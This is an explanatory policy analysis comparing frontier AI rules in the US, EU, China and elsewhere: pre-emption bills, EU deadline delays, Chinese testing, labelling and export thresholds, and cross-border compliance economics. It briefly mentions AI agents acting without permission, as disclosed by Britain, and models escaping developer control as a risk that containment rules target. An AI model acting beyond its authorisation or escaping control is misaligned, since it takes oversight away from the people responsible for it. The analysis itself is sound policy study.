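The draft's maximum fine would be $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that this may be less stringent than the state laws, which allow up to $3 million for a repeat violation and don't clearly limit the total for a single day. But the draft could be much harsher on a single long-running failure. A developer that went 30 days without publishing a required document could owe up to $30 million under the draft, compared with up to $1 million in California if the court treated the failure as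 one violation.

The draft would bar any state law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model. States could still regulate how companies offer and use AI products after release. That boundary is hard to draw, because a rule about a finished chatbot may force its developer to train the model differently. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the bar to affect the three frontier laws most. The bar would expire after three years, after which the federal duties would presumably remain as a floor. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

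**The FRONTIER Act** is a stand-alone bill drawn from that draft, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with two more Republicans and two Democrats. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, describes tiers of duties that increase with a developer's size, up to continuing assessments by licensed auditors for the very largest. An under secretary of commerce would set the minimum contents of a framework by rule and could adjust the thresholds as technology changes. State attorneys general could ask to receive incident reports. The bill would displace the state frontier laws but leave others in place, such as those on child safety.

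In August, one House Democrat was pressing for a September committee session to amend the bill and wanted to add language on containing AI systems, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. Congress then left for the November elections. Any bill it hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

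On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. It would let the federal government block a dangerous model, a power that none of the three state laws contains. The government could do so only if the Commerce Department persuaded a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

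Critics said the draft could make models harder to stop than they are now. A court deciding whether to block a model would owe no deference to the department or to outside evaluators, and it would have to weigh the harm to the developer and its users. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

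Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research. According to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), Bullock also called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs said the draft's pre-emption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

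All three legislative texts would therefore set a ceiling for state laws on frontier models, although the June draft's ceiling would be temporary.

### The case for one national rule

The usual argument for a national law is that companies can't comply with 50 different regimes. States had introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted 150 of them by July 2026, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). The December executive order emphasizes the burden on start-ups, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors promise developers "clear rules of the road".

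For frontier models, this argument is currently weak. Only three states have comprehensive laws, and Phillips-Robins and Singer find that because New York's law matches California's, developers avoid most of the extra burden that supporters of pre-emption predicted. The heavier duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, which excludes nearly every start-up. The federal bills would impose uniformity where states already largely agree, while mostly leaving in place the state laws that do vary, on subjects such as discrimination and chatbots for children.

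That agreement may not last. Illinois has already gone further than the other two, and Hashim expects stronger state laws soon. Similar bills have appeared in Michigan, Utah and Massachusetts, and each legislature may add its own auditor or deadline. A federal law could prevent a patchwork of state rules.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raises another objection that uniform state laws don't answer. In testimony to a hearing on *AI at a Crossroads*, he argued that Sacramento and Albany "should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation". When a few large states set the rule that every company follows, voters elsewhere have no say in it. The reply is that states can regulate what companies sell to their own residents, but this is less convincing for a duty that covers a company's in-house use of its models.

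Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that Congress should govern the national market and states should police harmful uses within their borders. They wrote the paper for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Under the *dormant Commerce Clause*, a constitutional doctrine, courts can strike down state laws whose burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds their local benefits. Perault and Ramaswamy think some bills in California and New York risk failing this test, but they were writing before either state had enacted its final text.

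### The case for letting states experiment

Supporters of state laws point out that Congress has had years to act and hasn't. When he signed SB 315, Governor Pritzker of Illinois said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported. The federal bills now before lawmakers also draw heavily on state laws, including California's. Even OpenAI has proposed a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

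However, the states' experiments have hardly begun. Illinois's first audits are due in 2028. If Congress enacted a three-year bar early in 2027, Illinois could not require audits until 2030, and nobody would learn how they compared with federal ones. Federal audits would also produce evidence, possibly better evidence if licensed auditors used comparable methods. But with only one audit design in use, it would be harder to tell whether another would have found more.

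States may also lack the staff to learn much from their own laws. Phillips-Robins and Singer note that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act offers a framework for analysing the incident and risk reports that companies submit. A federal agency with a large budget and access to classified information would be better able to analyse them.

Relying on one agency is risky because it may stop doing its job. The federal reporting rule for frontier developers ended when President Trump revoked Biden's order. A statute is much harder to revoke than an executive order, but an administration can still decline to enforce it. The June draft offers some protection by letting state attorneys general seek court orders against companies that break the federal rules, though they could not raise the federal standard.

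A ceiling is therefore more defensible if someone can raise it as models become more capable. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department do part of this by rule. Anthropic's draft would never let the department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so once state laws were displaced, only Congress could tighten the requirements. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a law that pre-empts many state safety laws should at least create a federal regime "that can evolve in time".

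## Are governments loosening rules to compete with one another?

While Congress debated whether to override state AI laws, the EU amended its AI Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's first high-risk rules six days before they were due to apply. People who think competition is weakening AI rules cite it as their main example. In mid-2025, CEPA had already asked whether Europe was experiencing a "Washington effect", in which light American rules push the EU to loosen its own.

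A government may loosen a rule to keep up with a rival or because nobody is ready to apply it. The resulting law can look the same in both cases, so the reasons for each change matter as much as the change itself.

### What the Omnibus changed

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the original proposal, appeared in November 2025. Parliament approved the final version the following June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. In that text, the European Union made these main changes:

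| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must support it, with no set level |
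| AI in machinery | AI Act applies directly | Similar requirements to move into machinery law by August 2028 |
| Sexual images of real people without consent; child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose AI models | Duties since 2 August 2025 | Same duties |

The delays of 16 and 12 months will have effects that last longer than the delays themselves, because the Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, until their design changes significantly. For example, a company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 would have had to comply from the first day under the old date. Now it can keep selling the same tool for years without complying, unless the tool is intended for public authorities, in which case the deadline is August 2030.

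The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which determines whether AI in a product counts as high-risk, and simplified paperwork for smaller companies. The Commission had proposed removing companies' duties to train staff and to register systems they had judged not to be high-risk, but legislators kept both duties in a weaker form.

The two new bans tighten the Act. They apply even to a company that never meant its system to produce the banned images, if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Agence Europe links the ban on "nudification" to a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot. Any frontier developer that sells an image generator in Europe now has to build in protections against this use.

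The AI Office gained powers too. It now has sole charge of most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include ChatGPT. Its staff can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose fines, including daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover. The change was partly a concession to companies, which had asked for one supervisor instead of many national ones. The European Commission estimated that the new tasks would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could find by moving existing employees.

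The only change to the Act's chapter on general-purpose models concerns codes of practice. The Commission can no longer formally approve a code and make it valid across the EU. It now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate, and developers can still rely on a code it finds adequate. In 2025 CEPA thought it most likely that the duties on these models would be delayed by 12 to 24 months along with the high-risk rules. The duties started on time, and enforcement of the Act's applicable rules began on 2 August 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

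### How much late standards explain

The recitals of the EU's final law attribute the delay to missing standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. JTC 21, the committee that writes the standards, had indeed fallen far behind. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reports that 77.5 percent of AI developers in one consultation named the timetable as their main difficulty. Consumer groups and other NGOs objected that a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance.

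The Commission also estimated what missing standards would cost. It surveyed members of the AI Pact, a voluntary programme for companies preparing for the Act. A fifth expected compliance costs to rise by more than 80 percent without standards, 13.33 percent expected a rise of 50 to 80 percent, and 26.67 percent expected 20 to 50 percent. The remaining 40 percent gave no figure. The Commission put the average rise at 34 percent, which this sum reproduces:

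0.20 × 80 + 0.1333 × 65 + 0.2667 × 35 ≈ 34

The Commission's 34 percent average is correct only if everyone who gave no figure expected no increase. Without them, the average would be about 57 percent. The survey had 44 responses, and the percentages would fit as few as 15 answers to this question. The Commission then applied the 34 percent to an earlier estimate of total costs to get €68 million to €204 million a year. Missing standards were a real problem, but the survey is very weak evidence for that estimate.

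Late standards also can't explain the whole law. The Commission had proposed that the high-risk rules apply six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other tools were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the Council made those the actual dates, so the rules for recruitment tools will wait until December 2027 even if every standard is ready by spring. Fixed dates make planning easier, which is a fair reason to prefer them, but the delay no longer depends on whether the standards are late, which was its official justification.

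The duty to train staff doesn't depend on technical standards. Yet removing it was the largest saving in the Commission's estimates, at about €223 million a year out of a possible €430 million (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*).

### Competitiveness and lobbying

The EU's competitiveness agenda explains those choices better, and officials have been open about it. In October 2025 the heads of EU governments called for "ambitious simplification packages" on digital rules, among others, to keep Europe competitive. The Commission's staff paper cites that call. It also cites a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, who warned that regulatory burdens can hold back EU companies "compared to other blocs". A year later, Draghi called for the EU to suspend the high-risk phase until it better understood the drawbacks, according to Silicon Continent's *Why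 is the AI Act so hard to kill?*

That is a competitive motive, although not the textbook one. The AI Act applies to sales in the EU, so companies gain little by moving away, but its requirements can deter them from selling there at all. An American building software that adapts lessons to each pupil told Silicon Continent he would stay out of the European market for this reason. According to the essay, American companies produced 40 large foundation models in a year, Chinese companies 15 and EU companies 3. The Act can hardly have caused that gap, since almost none of its duties applied yet.

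Industry groups lobbied hard for the changes. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE takes credit in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) for leading industry's calls for simplification since early 2025. Niestadt records that CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked for fixed deadlines of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Legislators chose those dates, but both were already in the Commission's proposal as backstops, so the match is only weak evidence that the lobbying worked. CCIA Europe also wanted developers to have a year to start marking the output of existing systems. The Commission had proposed six months, and legislators cut that to four.

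Critics disagree about whether the Omnibus went too far or not far enough. The Commission described its amendments as technical and did no impact assessment. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's chamber of labour, called this unacceptable for changes with such far-reaching consequences. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, wanted lighter demands on high-risk systems and found the changes "more cosmetic than real". They disagree partly because they assessed different texts. AK Europa was criticising the original package, which included a second bill on data protection, while Raposo was writing about the final law on AI.

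### American pressure

The American government openly opposed the EU's rules, but its main target was the Code of Practice, which the EU kept. In April 2025 the US mission in Brussels wrote to the Commission and several European governments to argue against the Code, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025). The Commission confirmed receiving the letter. *How the US government wants to rewrite EU’s code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Americans wanted the EU to pause the whole Act, or at least to make the Code more flexible and give trade secrets more protection.

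The Commission refused to drop the Code (Agence Europe, *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*) and published it that July. The letter may still have affected the wording, because it arrived while the Code was in draft. Even before the letter, some of the lawmakers behind the Act feared that the Commission would dilute the rules under pressure from Washington and American companies (Fortune, 2025). The companies seemed less hostile than their government. An AI Office official said the companies' attitude to the Code had not changed with the new administration (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*).

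Washington has also used trade policy. The US government's annual report on foreign trade barriers includes the AI Act and AI rules from five other jurisdictions, according to Public Citizen, an American consumer group. In May 2026 the US Trade Representative's office said that the EU still had to address non-tariff barriers and regulatory matters, according to Reuters' *USTR welcomes EU progress on trade deal* (2026). But the talks and possible sanctions described in ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) concern the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large online platforms.

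The recitals of the Omnibus don't mention American pressure, but governments seldom admit to giving way, so the pattern of cuts is better evidence. If Washington had dictated the Omnibus, the Code and the duties on general-purpose models should have been cut first, since they fall mostly on American developers. At most, American pressure added to a push for simplification that already had strong European support. Sweden's prime minister and a Czech deputy minister, for example, had both asked for more time and given practical reasons.

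### Canada, South Africa and Britain

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced he would resign as prime minister and had Parliament prorogued, which ends all unfinished government bills. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI two weeks later, so the bill's lapse can't have been a reaction to that. The next government's decisions are more consistent with competition between governments. It didn't revive the bill, and its AI minister said in mid-2025 that Canada would put less emphasis on regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI.

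South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026, reportedly because some of the sources it cited did not exist. Withdrawing it for that reason would not be an example of loosening rules to compete with other governments.

Britain is harder to judge. In 2024 the Labour government promised a law to regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models. Press reports in early 2025 claimed that ministers were delaying the bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration and partly to keep Britain attractive to AI companies. By July the plan had become a more comprehensive AI bill, which the technology secretary postponed to a parliamentary session expected to start in May 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). A broader bill takes longer to write, which could explain the delay. But if the press reports were right, Britain is the clearest of the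 three cases of a government hesitating for fear of losing investment.

None of these governments repealed a rule that developers were already following. These cases could therefore show, at most, that competition deters governments from being the first to regulate. It may do that without leading them to repeal existing rules.

### Which duties have loosened

Some governments moved towards tighter rules over the same period. Illinois added audits, the Trump administration asked agencies to identify frontier models by their cyber capabilities, and a member of Congress sought rules on containing AI systems soon after Britain disclosed cases of agents acting without permission. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that governments react to new dangers as well as to rivals. Illinois, for example, was building on laws that predated these events.

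Europe mostly loosened duties that many ordinary companies would have had to meet, such as checks on high-risk systems before sale, documentation and staff training. It expanded the bans and kept the duties on developers of general-purpose models. Perhaps legislators thought that relaxing rules for a few American companies would do little for European competitiveness. A simpler explanation is that the developers' duties already applied and had a finished Code, so nobody could argue that companies lacked the tools to comply.

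The clearest cuts to frontier duties have happened in the United States. Biden's reporting rule ended after a change of president, which is enough to explain its end without foreign competition. New York's decision to drop its ban on deploying dangerous models and match California comes closest so far to downward competition over frontier models.

The European Commission is reviewing the combined effect of all the EU's digital laws on competitiveness, and plans to identify further changes for the second half of its term, which ends in 2029. If it then proposed to weaken the duties on general-purpose models, it could not cite late standards as the reason, so the proposal would be stronger evidence that the EU is loosening rules to compete.

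## Do China's rules converge with those of other countries?

China has had binding national rules on AI services since 2022, before the EU or any American state had a law on frontier models. Some of these rules resemble foreign ones, especially the duty to label synthetic content. But most concern the content that models produce for the Chinese public, and catastrophic risk appears mainly in non-binding documents.

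### Filing, testing and public order

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, leads most AI rule-making, often jointly with other ministries. *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, from the University of Turku, describes China's approach as incremental, with separate rules for particular kinds of service.

| Date | Binding rule or official guideline | Main requirement | Main concern |
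|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Algorithm recommendation provisions | Services that could sway public opinion file their algorithms | Public opinion, consumer rights |
| January 2023 | Deep synthesis provisions | Labels on realistic fakes, plus filing | Deception |
| August 2023 | Interim measures for generative AI | Security assessment and filing | Content and public order |
| September 2025 | Labelling measures | Visible and hidden labels | Deception, tracing content to its source |
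| January 2026 | Cybersecurity Law amendment | Ethics guidelines and stronger risk assessment | General |
| April 2026 | Trial guideline on ethics review | Ethics committees; expert review of high-risk work | Public opinion, users' emotions, safety-critical decisions |

The 2023 measures matter most to model developers. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Unlike California's law, they exempt models that a company uses only in-house.

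Before launching a chatbot, a developer tests it against a national standard and files the results with the regulator's provincial office, where officials run their own tests. The standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90 percent of the model's answers to a random sample of 1,000 questions must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of legitimate ones.

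China therefore has numerical pass marks, which most frontier AI laws lack, but they suit content better than catastrophic risk. A model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, a failure rate that would be far too high for instructions on making a pathogen. The first version of the standard, from 2024, asked developers to watch for models that could deceive people or copy themselves, and for misuse in biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these.

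### Catastrophic risk in frameworks and pledges

The committee that wrote the testing standard also wrote China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document published in September 2024 and revised a year later. It lists weapons misuse, cyberattacks and loss of human control alongside bias and harmful content, and recommends precautions for each. Many of these risks also appear in the EU's Code of Practice, but the framework doesn't require developers to assess them or report the results.

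Chinese companies have also made promises. Zhipu (Z.ai) signed the Seoul commitments. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic pledge to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses and protect their data. The pledge covers many of the same practices as the Seoul commitments, but it doesn't commit companies to naming a level of risk at which they would stop.

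The nearest Chinese equivalent to a Western safety framework came from a state-backed laboratory. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework with "red lines" for cyberattacks, biological threats, manipulation and loss of control. The same month, the Future of Life Institute, an American advocacy group, reported that neither Zhipu nor DeepSeek had published a framework.

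Some Chinese policy specialists want clearer limits. In a journal from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), Li Yan, a researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, calls for scientifically defined risk thresholds. The Chinese and American governments have also begun to discuss severe risks. They agreed to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents with advanced AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The channel could help in a crisis even if the two countries never adopt similar duties for developers.

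### Labels in China, the EU and India

Labelling is the best test of convergence because China, the EU and India now all regulate it in some detail. According to the University of Turku comparison, it is a particularly notable point of agreement between China and the EU, though scope and execution vary. India regulates labelling through amendments to its rules for online platforms.

| | China's labelling measures | EU AI Act, Article 50 | India's 2026 rules |
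|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale | 20 February 2026 |
| Visible label | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes that could mislead | Deepfakes, and unreviewed text on matters of public interest | Realistic synthetic images, audio and video |
| Hidden mark | Metadata that identifies the provider and the item | Any effective machine-readable mark | Metadata with a unique identifier, where feasible |
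| Platforms' role | Look for marks and label posts | No duty under this article | Large platforms ask uploaders to declare synthetic content and check the answer |

All three combine a label for people with a machine-readable mark. China probably didn't take the basic idea from the EU, because it has required labels on realistic fake audio and video since January 2020, and the European Commission didn't propose its disclosure duty until April 2021. There is also no clear sign that the Commission copied China. Convincing fakes were spreading widely by then, and a label is an obvious response.

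China's rules mostly differ from other countries' in their unusual details. A Chinese platform must choose between three labels, depending on whether the content has a hidden mark, has only been declared synthetic by its uploader, or merely looks synthetic. Neither the EU nor India has copied this scale.

India's draft rules of October 2025 came seven weeks after China's measures took effect, and they also specified the size of the label. On an image 1,000 pixels square, China's technical standard requires characters at least 50 pixels high. India's draft would have required a label covering a tenth of the image, such as a strip 100 pixels high across its full width. India dropped the one-tenth requirement from the final rules.

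The strongest hint that India borrowed from China is that both require platforms to check uploads. But India already regulated online content through platforms, so its officials could easily have arrived at this requirement independently. This evidence suggests that, on labelling, countries mostly responded separately to a shared problem.

### What the shared vocabulary conceals

Under the labelling rules, a company can put one kind of hidden mark on its images to serve both China's interest in tracing content and the EU's interest in transparency. This also complicates Guo and Zhang's argument that the EU, the US and China govern such different things that technical adjustments can't align their rules. They reached that conclusion after finding that the word "safety" appears alongside different terms in each power's documents.

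Guo and Zhang scored pairs of words on a scale where 0 means the words appear together as often as chance would predict and 1 means they always appear together. The word most strongly associated with "safety" scored 0.517 in the EU texts, 0.383 in the American texts and 0.242 in the Chinese texts.

These three results are not equally reliable. If the fifteen-word stretch moves along the text one word at a time, as the published counts suggest, each use of a word falls within fifteen stretches. The number of uses is then:

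- "health" in the EU texts: 975 ÷ 15 = 65
- "stability" in the Chinese texts: 135 ÷ 15 = 9
- "robustness" in the American texts: 15 ÷ 15 = 1

The American result would therefore depend on a single use of the word. In the Chinese texts, "stability" scores only slightly higher than "testing" (0.226), so the data are weak evidence that *anquan*, the Chinese word for safety, means social order rather than technical safety.

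The study also maps how words connect to one another. In the American texts, the most connected word is "risk", which Guo and Zhang interpret as a probability of harm to be managed. In the EU texts, it is "high-risk", a legal category that triggers duties. The most influential terms in the Chinese network concern generated content and its labelling, which fits the rules China has passed. This is better evidence that the same vocabulary can support different regulatory aims.

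### An international body based in Shanghai

China's AI diplomacy concentrates on access to AI for developing countries. China prefers to work through the United Nations rather than the G7, to which it doesn't belong. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that 29 countries signed up as founding members a year later. They compare the organization to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up to finance development, except that the new body mainly offers access to models.

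Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, hopes that countries that adopt Chinese models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" attached to them. Rules would then spread with the models rather than through copied statutes. But this may not work well with models that anyone can modify. Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Alibaba's Qwen, but using Qwen doesn't oblige Singapore to adopt Chinese rules, and its engineers can retrain the model to suit local ones.

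### Why open-weight models test any global floor

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* defines *open-weight* models as those whose weights anyone can download, use and modify. The best open-weight models are Chinese. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ranked first on a leaderboard for one kind of coding, and Moonshot published its weights eleven days later. Cheung and Wang report that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and that developers have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen.

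A law can still require the developer of an open model to test it before release and to withhold the weights if the results are bad, but the developer loses most of its control once the weights are published. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter requests, suspend abusive customers, fix faults or withdraw the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model offline, train it to stop refusing dangerous requests and pass on the altered copy. Neither the developer nor a regulator can recall or track the copies.

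Regulators could put duties on whoever modifies the model, but these duties are hard to enforce against anonymous users and tend to apply only to large changes. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is 10²⁵ operations, far more than anyone needs to remove the model's refusals.

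This makes a safety floor unusually sensitive to a single exception. If nine developers withhold a dangerous capability and a tenth publishes a model that has it, people everywhere can obtain it, including in the nine developers' home countries. Restraint by the nine still delays access, but only until an open model has the same capability.

An American export rule of January 2025 would have exempted open-weight models, and also closed models less powerful than the best open one, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models. The government rescinded the rule before it took effect.

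A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of China's largest models changes little, because few people have enough computing power to run them at a dangerous scale. This argument is reasonable for the very largest models, but less reassuring about a small group that rents chips for a single cyberattack, or about smaller models derived from the large ones.

China also has strong reasons to resist a ban on open weights. DeepSeek's founder told investors that China has only 5 percent of America's computing power, and open release lets developers elsewhere help improve its models. Open release also gives Chinese chipmakers models to design for. Zhipu's head of product said openness was the company's only way into the American market, where customers don't trust a service run from China. China could therefore be the party least willing to accept a ban in a negotiation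 by consensus, even if it accepted strict rules on other subjects.

### The export controls of October 2026

Beijing has begun to set limits on what leaves the country. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. Large models would need an export licence if they meet any one of three conditions, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026):

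- at least 10²⁶ operations of training compute
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations

The first condition is the clearest sign of borrowing in any Chinese AI rule. Biden's executive order introduced the same number, and Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the rescinded American export rule used it too. 荣 (2026) reports in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that China's commerce ministry said it had consulted common international practice. But the Chinese draft uses the number to decide which technology may be exported, while California uses it to decide which developers must publish safety frameworks.

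The other two conditions catch models that a compute threshold would miss. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion of them for each token, and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Its training compute is:

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is below even the EU's threshold, yet the model would need a Chinese export licence. The top-ten condition also adjusts automatically as models improve.

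The draft has both economic and safety aims. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) stress the need to keep core technology in the country. The ministry also cites misuse. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), restrict tools that find software vulnerabilities. But foreigners could still use a restricted model through an app or a paid connection, so the controls would do little about misuse of models that developers still run from China.

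The controls do not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. New open releases are not exempt, but the ministry lists them among the cases for automatic licensing. 荣 identifies Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as models above the parameter limit. The exemption would cover the published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max but not ERNIE 5.0, whose weights are closed.

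Licensing could still become a way to check models before they are published. At a roundtable that China's Supreme People's Court convened in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed simple filing for basic open models, security assessments for frontier ones, and little or no release for those that affect national security. His scheme would let China withhold dangerous weights without giving up open release in general.

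The draft has not had that effect so far. Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since the day the draft appeared. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open-source release and overseas licensing, according to a state-affiliated account cited in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). According to the same account, exports linked to cooperation among members of the new Shanghai organisation would receive extra support.

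## When does a developer apply one jurisdiction's rules everywhere?

A company that sells a model in Paris, Tokyo and San Francisco can build one version that satisfies the strictest government, or it can treat each market differently. The choice depends largely on *divisibility*, meaning how cheaply the company can treat markets differently. Bradford's theory predicts a weaker Brussels effect when this is cheaper.

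### What can differ between markets

Whether a developer applies one jurisdiction's rules everywhere depends on what the rules require, because some parts of an AI product are easy to vary by country and others are very hard.

| Requirement | How a company could confine it to one market | Cost of doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Change the training data, or train the model to refuse certain requests | Build and run a second model | High |
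| Filter dangerous requests and answers | Switch the filter on or off by the customer's location | Low |
| Protect the weights from theft | Guard only the copies in that market | Low, but pointless, since a thief needs only one copy |
| Test the model before release | Release it elsewhere before the tests are complete | Low, unless the model turns out to be dangerous |
| Report to a regulator | Send the report only to that regulator | Very low |

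A second model remains expensive after training because each version needs its own computing capacity. Chips running one version can't serve the other's customers without loading different weights. *The EU AI Act*, a briefing by the London law firm Slaughter and May, describes running different models for different regions as "often prohibitively compute-intensive".

In April 2026 Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argued that AI compliance is mostly cheap and can be varied by jurisdiction. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his reasoning, companies complied with the GDPR by rebuilding the systems that collect, process and store personal data, and then had no economic reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. An AI company, by contrast, can leave its trained model unchanged and vary the documents around it, such as risk assessments and disclosures. European customers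 get the full set, and customers elsewhere get whatever their own law requires. The second set of documents costs little because the company has already paid for the expensive part, the model.

Christoph makes an exception for frontier models. Rules on reducing their risks may eventually force developers to change the model itself, and EU requirements could then shape the models people use everywhere. He thinks this will happen only if the EU specifies the requirements early enough. That condition makes sense because a developer that learns of a requirement after training may find it cheaper to patch the model for Europe than to train a new one for all markets.

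M. V. Iradukunda had already made the opposing case in October 2025, in an essay for the ILINA Program, an African research programme on AI safety. The essay argues that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model throughout, not to the product built around it, and that customising a model for every market would cost too much, so companies that sign the Code would end up following it worldwide.

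Christoph and Iradukunda both expect a rule about the model itself to spread beyond the jurisdiction that made it, but they disagree about how much of the Code is about the model. Iradukunda overstates how much is, because the Code also covers filters, which a company can switch off by location, and reports that go only to the AI Office. But Christoph's distinction between documents and models isn't as sharp as it seems, because a developer can't write an honest report on a model's dangers without testing it, and the results hold for every copy of that model. EU law doesn't oblige the company to act on those results in Texas, but its managers will have read them before they decide whether to release the model there.

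### The decision rule

The choice arises for companies that sell both inside and outside the strict market. As Siegmann and Anderljung observed, this overlap is what makes a de facto Brussels effect possible. Such a company pays to comply in the strict market either way, so that cost drops out of the comparison. It should apply the strict rule everywhere when:

cost of applying the rule in all other markets < cost of keeping two versions

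Suppose a government requires extra safety training that makes a model slightly less useful, and that this loses the developer 0.5 percent of its revenue. The developer earns $40 billion a year in other markets, so using the safer model there would cost:

0.005 × $40 billion = $200 million

Building and running a second model would cost $500 million. The developer saves $300 million by giving everyone the safer one.

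Now suppose the government requires detailed disclosures about each product. Making the same disclosures in other markets would cost $20 million, mostly for legal review and lawsuits from customers who relied on them. Separate paperwork for the strict market would cost $2 million, so the developer makes these disclosures only there and saves $18 million.

These figures are invented, but they show how a company could apply a safety measure everywhere and a disclosure rule only where it is required, even if the safety measure costs ten times as much.

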